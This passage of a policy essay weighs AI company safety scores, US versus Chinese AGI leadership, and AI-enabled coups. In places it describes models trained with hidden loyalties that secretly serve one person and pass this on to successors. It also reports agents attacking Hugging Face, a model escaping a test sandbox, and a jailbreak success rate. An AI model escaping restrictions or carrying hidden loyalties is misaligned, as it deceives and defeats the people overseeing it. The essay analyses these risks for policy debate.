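| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average without Anthropic | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.27 |

Five of Anthropic's six rivals scored higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, as expected in a race to the top. But most of the improvement came in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, every rival's score fell except Meta's, and xAI's fell by almost half. Anthropic's score hardly changed, so its rivals' gains brought them closer to it.

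The companies' grades for safety policies alone have diverged. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+. By July, Anthropic had risen to a B-, even though it had dropped its promise to pause, while Google DeepMind had fallen to a C. Meta rose from D+ to C-, and xAI fell from D+ to D.

Small differences in these scores mean little. The indicators changed between editions, and the graders used their own judgment about what to emphasize. Companies that disclose less tend to score worse, whatever they do in private. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights.

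The index may itself put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that hardly any companies were interested in its survey at first, and that more than half now respond. But in 2026 xAI failed to respond for the first time, so bad publicity doesn't seem to influence every company.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Membership may spread good practices, but these companies also build the most capable models and have the most to report. The average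 for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent, perhaps partly because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

Together, these studies suggest that the race to the top works mainly among companies that already take safety somewhat seriously. That limits its value, because a single careless developer near the frontier could still cause a catastrophe. *Don't rely on a race to the top* therefore argues that competitive pressure needs to be backed by a legal minimum standard of safety that binds every developer.

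### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Critics of Anthropic's strategy think it also speeds up the race, because another strong competitor gives the others a reason to release models sooner and spend more, and its successes show them what is possible. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic gets other companies both to race and to work on safety. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate. Some critics also believed that Anthropic had promised not to push AI capabilities forward, although many of its employees disputed this.

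The trade is worse the more safety depends on time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe halves with each year of safety work before AGI. If a careful company's presence brings AGI forward by six months, its influence has to cut the risk by about 29 percent to make up for the lost time. If the risk falls by only 10 percent a year, a cut of about 5 percent is enough. So people who favor delay because they expect a lot from extra time should be the most worried about a careful company that speeds up AGI.

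Nobody knows how much Anthropic has accelerated the field. Without it, many of its researchers would probably have worked for another developer, and its investors might have funded one. The total effort going into AI development would have been smaller, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic's influence on safety is just as hard to measure, so Amodei's view that the company's record "validates the overall strategy" is stronger than the public evidence supports.

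A careful company might avoid much of the problem by staying slightly behind the frontier. Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place. Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's GPT-4 when it published the first safety policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind still followed with their own within months. Anthropic's stronger position in 2026 didn't stop its rivals from weakening their commitments. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a careful leader could give up first place and keep most of its influence, as long as it stayed close enough for rivals to compete with it for staff and customers.

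### Telling influence from convergence

Companies can become more alike because they face the same laws, incidents and expert advice, even if they don't influence one another. Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish this from a race to the top.

- **Recruits' reasons.** Anthropic could publish which practices its recruits mentioned to rivals, and when. If rivals adopted those practices sooner than equally useful ones that nobody mentioned, Amodei's account would look much stronger.
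- **Companies outside a law's reach.** If a practice spreads to developers that no law requires to adopt it, regulation is a less likely explanation.
- **Costly practices.** Publishing a policy is cheap. A company that accepts a slower release because a rival did so gives much better evidence of influence.
- **Changes of rank.** If the same company's practices spread faster when it leads than when it trails, then being first matters, and a unilateral delay would cost it influence.

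Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors could soon provide evidence that a careful leader can slow its rivals by example. The wait uses up some of the company's lead, and no law yet requires it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a similar wait before a law or a new incident forced them to, that would be the clearest evidence so far.

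## Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

A slowdown that binds every American developer keeps those developers in the same order but lets Chinese developers catch up. How much that matters depends on *u*, the value of a world shaped by the second developer's AGI relative to one shaped by the first's. Many Americans assume that *u* is low when the second developer is Chinese. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the US government), by a citizen of neither country, asks whether anyone has written a justification for this assumption. Anthropic and its chief executive have each written a detailed one.

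### The case for an American lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match that year's biggest advances until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their computer systems, sell their AI abroad and set the rules for it. In the second future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China spreads them quickly through its economy and armed forces, breaks into critical infrastructure in most countries, and sells cheap AI to much of the developing world.

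China isn't ahead in either of the paper's scenarios, although Anthropic's introduction mentions the possibility. The paper therefore compares a long American lead with a short one. It argues partly that a close race pressures companies and governments on both sides to be less careful. That is a reason to want a large gap, but a large Chinese lead would also relieve that pressure.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei makes a clearer case against a Chinese lead itself. He describes four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance that can read and interpret all electronic communication, propaganda tailored to each person, and superhuman strategic advice. He worries most about the CCP having them, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He worries next about democracies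 with advanced AI.

The argument is that a Chinese lead would be worse for people in China, that it would be worse for everyone else, and that the harm would be permanent.

### People in China

Autocrats need police officers, soldiers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. AI could do their work without refusing. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale human officers couldn't manage alone. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI, and that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China.

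This is good evidence that the Chinese government would use powerful AI for repression, but much weaker evidence that it matters who gets AGI first. To control its own population, a government needs capable AI, but not necessarily the best in the world. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, China gets each new capability a year or two late. Amodei accepts that several powers could each have strong AI and still repress their own people.

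An American lead protects people in China only if the United States uses it to change how their government behaves. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, partly by using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from within. He doesn't explain how that would end repression in a large country with nuclear weapons. If Chinese developers learn from American models, an American slowdown might even delay new tools of repression in China.

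### People elsewhere

Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like it, Anthropic says, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model for defense. China also exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats suppress dissent.

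Critics reply that if the danger is aggression abroad, autocracy at home is the wrong thing to measure. A government that oppresses its own people can still leave other countries alone, and elected governments can start wars. The United States has used force overseas far more than China has in recent decades.

But China may have been restrained only because it was weaker. A commenter in *About the US vs. China argument* raises this possibility after noting that China seems less interventionist. In a forum discussion started by DMMF, one participant sees nothing in China like Japan's expansionism in the 1930s, apart from Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Another, who spent almost a decade in China, thinks it is as imperialistic as other powers but has been less successful.

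AGI could remove that weakness, so China's past restraint is limited evidence about what it would do with a lead. As the critics say, autocracy doesn't by itself predict conquest, but an autocrat who wants a war has fewer people to persuade, and autonomous weapons would mean fewer still. Taiwan is the most obvious place where a Chinese lead could result in a war that an American lead might deter.

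Anthropic argues less convincingly that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. China already has considerable influence over those rules from second place. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the standards cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law without leading in AI. In Anthropic's own second scenario, China gains influence by selling models that are slightly worse and much cheaper. The leader's example may matter more for other norms, such as the taboo on AI-run mass surveillance that Amodei wants democracies to establish.

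### Permanence

Anthropic and Amodei differ somewhat on whether a lead would last. *2028* describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. On that view, China could take the lead in 2028 and lose it in 2030. In his essay, Amodei worries about a runaway advantage, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

Permanent Chinese control over other countries would require a decisive strategic advantage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that superintelligence would provide one, and says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that nuclear security specialists have a very hard time accepting the idea. Amodei argues that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a country could also gain control of others through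 surveillance and propaganda, without a nuclear response ever making sense. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

Permanent authoritarian rule is more plausible inside China than beyond its borders. Autocratic governments often fall when soldiers refuse to fire on crowds or members of the elite change sides, and a government that could use AI to enforce its orders would be less vulnerable to either. But the Chinese government could use AI this way without leading the world in it.

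### American checks and uncontrolled AI

American democracy may not survive AGI unchanged either. Amodei acknowledges that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, democratic governments could use them to get around the safeguards that stop them from turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The US government could probably record public conversations on a huge scale without violating the Constitution, and AI could infer many citizens' loyalties from the recordings. Critics quoted by The Decoder point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants.

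Defenders of an American lead can answer that the United States at least starts with elections, independent courts and a free press. One participant in the DMMF discussion asked whether anyone could safely argue on a Chinese forum that America would be the better steward of global safety. Another, who had taught at a Chinese university, replied that people there can discuss AI risk quite freely but can't criticize the CCP or Xi Jinping. Those are the topics that matter most for stopping an abuse of power. American institutions make abuse less likely under an American lead, but how much less depends on how well they hold up.

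If nobody can control the AI, neither country's institutions matter. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests that the national security framing may be misguided for this reason, and assumes only for the sake of argument that AGI will be controllable. But even someone who expects AGI to be very hard to control should care which country leads if one country's developers are more likely to achieve control.

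### Which country would be more careful?

The Chinese government has strong powers over AI companies. Since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of this regulation concerns political content, which American researchers wouldn't normally count as AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and American ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

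Even so, Chinese regulators have planned for a loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes several steps:

- A safety framework from September 2024 said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.
- The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.
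- Guidelines for AI agents in May 2026 required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, and said that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

China's 2025 emergency plan also put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still had no national law devoted to AI as of November 2026. China's planning agency promised that month to speed up work on one. The agency also plans safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but AiSeek's news summary *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gives no timetable for them. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law either.

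Enforcement in China may be unreliable. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a report that calls it "selective and uneven", because regulators work in campaigns that follow the party's priorities. If Xi decided that caution was worthwhile, Chinese regulators could probably slow companies there faster than American regulators could slow theirs, but couldn't stop him if he decided to race.

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, Qing (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.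 Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Qing's essay recommends sharing safety technology, leaving industry room to experiment, and starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. It doesn't propose slowing down, so Chinese leaders could take the risk seriously and still refuse a slowdown, as many American officials have.

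One reason may be that they trust the state to stop a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests Beijing could simply pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. That could work if officials noticed the problem early and the AI was running on servers they controlled. It would do little against a system that hid its intentions or had already copied itself abroad.

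Chinese companies have a worse public record on safety than the leading American ones. Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In US government tests using a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

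These comparisons mostly measure protection against misuse, which is only part of what developers would need to control AGI. Neither country has a good record on control. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong (2026) blames the OpenAI incident on America's market-driven approach and its low attention to safety. American companies also differ greatly from one another, and xAI's latest score from the Future of Life Institute was below that of Z.ai, a Chinese company.

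Chinese companies may also be less careful because they are behind. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that these companies see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American companies' work on alignment and security. A Chinese company in the lead would have to do more of that work itself.

China has experts who could help with AI safety. Some of its leading AI thinkers have set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association faces substantial challenges at home. The heads of two state-backed laboratories are among the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

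Based on current practices, a leading Chinese company would probably be less likely than Anthropic to keep control of AGI, and perhaps about as likely as the least careful American developers. This could change if the Chinese state imposed strict controls once it expected AGI soon.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Officials compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. In August a vice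 minister said that industry was using AI at every stage from research to maintenance (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But they may mean something different by AGI than Americans do. Thompson quotes an essay in which Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come through robots and other contact with the physical world. jacquesthibs's impression is that the companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

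The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but that the government hasn't made it the main goal. If so, an American slowdown is less likely to let China reach AGI first than Washington assumes. But a Chinese company could reach AGI without a national project, and the government might start one after a convincing demonstration. China could also gain power without being first. Anthropic thinks that a country with slightly weaker models could win overall by adopting them faster.

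Claims about a race can also benefit the people who make them. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such claims may encourage the race they describe by persuading Beijing that Washington wants to use AI to dominate China.

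### How the slowdown looks from elsewhere

Many Chinese commentators think American calls for a slowdown are meant to preserve American dominance. Li Yong, a trade researcher Qi interviewed, called them a "packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said Americans expect other countries to treat America as America would treat them. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the Chinese government holds a similar view.

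Anthropic's paper gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In it, Anthropic openly seeks a lead of one to two years and tighter limits on China's chips, and argues that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Beijing would see an offer to slow down on those terms as an offer to stay behind. But the safety concerns aren't necessarily a pretext, since Qing describes much the same danger and American companies have paused some of their own work.

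The suspicion also hinders Chinese safety advocates. The US government's 2025 AI plan opens by saying the country is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when it came out, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

People in other countries have different worries. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* raises the question of what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. American democracy offers foreigners less than it offers Americans, because foreigners can't vote out an American president and Amodei's firmest limits on surveillance apply to *domestic* surveillance. A Taiwanese or Japanese citizen who relies on American protection could still strongly prefer an American lead.

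Many governments may care more about access to AI than about who builds AGI first. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI. China is courting the rest with cheap open models and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Singapore has been considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. Zhou (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that governments and companies in Europe use Chinese open models partly to avoid relying on a single American supplier.

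### How much worse?

Rough arithmetic shows which of the three claims matters most for *u*. China has about 17 percent of the world's people. If a Chinese lead halved the value of all their lives, an American lead left them unharmed, and nothing changed elsewhere, *u* would be about 0.92. Even if repression made those lives worth nothing, *u* would be 0.83. In the earlier example, a unilateral delay was worthwhile if *u* was above 0.8 and waiting itself did no harm. Harm inside China is therefore not enough to rule out a delay in that example, especially as much of that harm could happen under an American lead too.

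A much lower value requires a substantial chance of lasting worldwide tyranny. The next table shows *u* for different chances that each country's lead would end that way. It counts such tyranny as worth nothing, like extinction, and still assumes that a Chinese lead would otherwise halve the value of life in China.

| Chance under a Chinese lead | 0% under an American lead | 10% under an American lead | 20% under an American lead |
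|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Someone who trusts American institutions completely should oppose the delay in the earlier example if the chance of tyranny under a Chinese lead is above about 13 percent. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of tyranny under an American lead can still support the delay if the chance under a Chinese lead is up to 21 percent. These figures assume that the leader keeps control of its AI, so if China were less likely to keep control, that would be a separate reason to oppose the delay.

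*u* also depends on moral views. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a fairly utilitarian approach and finds some common objections to the CCP less decisive in the long run than they seem, but says that valuing democracy or human rights for their own sake makes such a future look considerably worse. Someone who considers permanent totalitarianism worse than extinction could make *u* negative. A Chinese official who expects American domination would put *u* above 1, and so might someone in a poor country who expects China to share AI more widely.

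For someone who values political freedom but has doubts about both governments, anything from about 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable. The low end requires roughly an even chance that a Chinese lead would end in worldwide tyranny. The high end fits someone who expects any lead to be temporary, since neither country could then impose its system on the rest of the world.

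## Could any leader use AGI to seize power?

A country that isn't a dictatorship when it builds AGI could still become one as a result. A president, a party leader or a chief executive could use AI that obeys them to take power nobody gave them. If this is a serious danger in every country, a delay that lets a different country build AGI first does less harm than it seems. But the delay may also make a power grab easier or harder.

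### The need for other people

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Protesters got in their way, many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote the decree down within hours. If Yoon had commanded drones and an automated police force that followed his orders exactly, they would not have been slowed by reluctance.

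Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and these people can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slow, unplanned loss of human influence, but rulers' dependence on human cooperation also protects people from a ruler who deliberately tries to seize power.

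Better alignment doesn't solve this problem. A would-be dictator has little use for an AI that nobody can control, but could use one that reliably does what its owner wants to replace the people who might have refused to help.

### How a small group could do it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three mechanisms in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The most overt is to build AI that is loyal to one person. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when they are illegal. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernization until hardly anyone is left who could refuse an order.

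An AI model's loyalties can also be hidden. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person's interests. The army and the government might then adopt the model without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. If the model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Finally, a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computer systems and plan strategy. Everyone else would have to defend themselves with weaker AI.

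Only exclusive access depends much on having a lead in AI. A president who wants to take over a country doesn't need the world's best AI, and neither does a government that represses its own people. But a company that wants to overpower its own government needs a large lead.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes two ways an AI company might seize power. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could give a company AI vastly more powerful than its rivals'. The government might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect it from the same AI. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government's AI systems would in effect be double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best models to itself and secretly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

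*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would usually lead to a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds it first. In its example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the training program decides to seize power. The president can't stop this, because whoever controls the superintelligence can defeat any opposition. The example assumes that the system obeys the head of the program. If it obeyed the law, or needed the agreement of several institutions before it acted, one official couldn't use it this way. So "by default" roughly means "unless someone sets up such safeguards in time", which is an argument for delay if people would use the extra time to do so.

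A small group might also end up in control without breaking any law. Hadshar described one such future to the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more abrupt version, in which a large enough intelligence explosion turns the first AGI project into a de facto world government.

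### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most detailed estimate: about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

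| Route | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI (A1) | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company (D2) | One of the two largest routes |
| All routes through company leaders alone | About 8% |
| All routes | About 23% |

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. If company leaders acting alone account for 8 points, heads of government must account for 12 to 15. Company leaders account for less mainly because their own governments could notice the threat and step in, an obstacle that a president working with a company wouldn't face. One reader of *Could a company overpower nations?* thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control what their models aim for.

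These figures are mostly judgement. The ranges are wide, and nonplus combines gut estimates of the totals with a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but small errors in the parts compound. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole route has a 6 percent chance. At 60 percent per step, the total rises to 13 percent, and few people could say whether 50 or 60 percent was right for any single step.

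The overall probability of this outcome also depends on the two assumptions. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment has a 70 percent chance of being solved if it does, that probability would be about 13 percent. This is still very high for something that could be permanent.

The estimate also matters when comparing an American lead with a Chinese one. Most leading companies are American, so most of the 8 points for company leaders would presumably fall under an American lead, as would much of the D2 route. If these numbers are right, the chance that an American lead ends in rule by a few people is about 10 percent or more. In the earlier comparison with China, a 10 percent chance of tyranny under an American lead raised the acceptable chance under a Chinese lead from 13 to 21 percent.

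Within one country, it may matter less which company leads. A head of government needs only one willing company near the frontier. A scrupulous leading company therefore blocks the D2 route only if the companies close behind it would also refuse, or if its lead is so long that their AI is no substitute.

### The lesser evil

People who seek this kind of power probably think that somebody will have it and that the others would be worse. Few would describe themselves as would-be dictators. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacks this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that people who think their AI company is being reckless should quit and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open what he calls plan C. Under that plan, the good companies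 would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to work on safety, and release the AI at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

Buterin compares plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to race ahead. He finds Alexander's version far more thoughtful in tone, but functionally much the same. In both, powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should accelerate. Equating them seems too quick, because using a lead for safety is very different from using it for domination. But outsiders can't tell how a lead will be used until it exists, and by then they may have no way to object.

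CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is already following a plan like this. In CA23's view, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use up its lead on alignment research, finish the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that ends the danger from rival projects. CA23 infers this from the company's behavior; Anthropic has not announced such a plan. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, but also lists arguments in its favor. One is that people today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power itself.

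Every developer can use that argument. If four company heads each believe that they are the most trustworthy, at least three are wrong, and all four have a reason to keep racing. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario that preceded *AI 2040*, predicted that such a race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A company head who expects the same can still choose to race if the alternative seems to be a rival in control, which they consider worse. A leader who sincerely believes this may be harder to stop than a cynic.

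### What a delay changes

A delay can make a power grab harder by letting rivals catch up. Exclusive access to AGI is dangerous only if the leader is far ahead, so it is best to close the gap before research gains compound. In *AI 2040*, this is intentional, and dozens of companies catch up to the frontier while the world waits for superintelligence.

Cotra argues that keeping several companies level would tighten the race and leave less slack for safety work. It would also be hard to keep them precisely level. Keeping companies level does conflict with safety while they are free to race, but much less during a coordinated delay, because a company that isn't allowed to go faster gains nothing by skimping on safety.

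A delay also gives people time to build checks. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would verify both. Selling the models could let rivals copy them and hackers misuse them. Training models to obey the law doesn't shorten anyone's lead, but it offers less protection against a head of government who can change the law or decide how officials interpret it.

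The same delay could help an autocracy overtake, which is already one of the two largest routes. This danger comes almost entirely from delays that bind only the democracies. Some kinds of power concentration also don't require superintelligence. The oligarchs in Hadshar's example could use a long delay to entrench themselves with existing AI.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act as a possible way for a US president to enforce the delay. The law lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. By monopolizing the necessary computing power, a president might in effect ban frontier training outside a government project without formally nationalizing any company. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, though experts disagree about whether it would work without Congress or the courts.

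An international delay could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that its plan would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time, and found this at least as frightening as superintelligence. The objection is strongest if the officials who forbid others to train AI can exempt themselves, because they would then have legally enforced exclusive access. An inspectorate that can switch machines off but can't train models on them is much less dangerous. Two hostile governments that inspect each other's data centers would also each have a motive to expose the other's secret projects.

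The following table adds up these effects. Only the 23 percent total and the 8 percent for company leaders come from nonplus. The other figures are invented, and all of them assume superintelligence and solved alignment.

| Type of delay | Autocracy overtakes | Democratic head of government | Company leader alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 8% | 23% |
| Democracies alone, no new checks | 11% | 8% | 8% | 27% |
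| Democracies alone, with new checks | 11% | 6% | 5% | 22% |
| All main rivals, with new checks | 7% | 6% | 5% | 18% |
| All main rivals, enforced by unsupervised officials | 7% | 13% | 3% | 23% |

In this example, a unilateral delay is barely worthwhile even if the democracies use it well. A coordinated delay does better, but its whole benefit disappears if it gives its enforcers too much power, because that power makes a coup by a government easier even as it makes one by a company less likely. So the benefit of a delay may depend more on what its enforcers are allowed to run than on how long it lasts.

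### One project or several?

Officials could enforce a delay most easily if there were only one AGI project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether the West should merge its AGI efforts and gives arguments on both sides of nearly every point.

| Issue | How one project could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No other Western project to beat | Teams inside it may still compete, regulation could restrain several projects, and companies would stop competing on safety |
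| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause | China might merge its projects too, or blockade Taiwan, and bureaucracy could slow the American one |
| Theft of model weights | Fewer systems to protect, and government-grade security | A bigger prize would attract earlier and more serious attacks |

The point about China matters most for deciding whether to delay. A longer lead should make it easier to slow down at the crucial time between human-level AI and superintelligence. But a government that has merged its country's AI companies to beat China may find it politically harder to stop, and so leave its lead unused, even if it is further ahead than before.

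Forethought finds the case for merging AGI projects weaker when it considers the risk of a power grab. A single project would have more resources than any one of several, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would therefore be easier to build hidden loyalties into its models. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would be weaker in comparison. It would also be closer to the government, because it would get more of the president's attention than any one of several projects would.

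Good design could reduce these dangers. The government could publish the project's risk analyses, forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a government can repeal these rules, whereas competing companies have to sell their models to stay in business. Forethought hasn't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power.

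Forethought's best guess is that merging AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, though it calls the overall effect very unclear. The guess depends partly on a low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, below 10 percent. Suppose that a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would be worth it if the initial risk were 50 percent, because it would cut the risk by 12.5 points, but not if the initial risk were 10 percent, because it would cut it by only 2.5. Forethought also wrote before the incidents of 2026, which make it harder to be confident that several competing companies can keep their AI under control.

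Some designs fall between one project and several. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then pass slightly weaker models to private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A third design would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit how far it could pull ahead. Central approval seems the most promising of these for anyone who wants a delay, because it allows a slowdown without putting all the strongest AI in one place. However, it gives the approving body a great deal of power over which company leads.

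### Would rule by a few be better than rule by AI?

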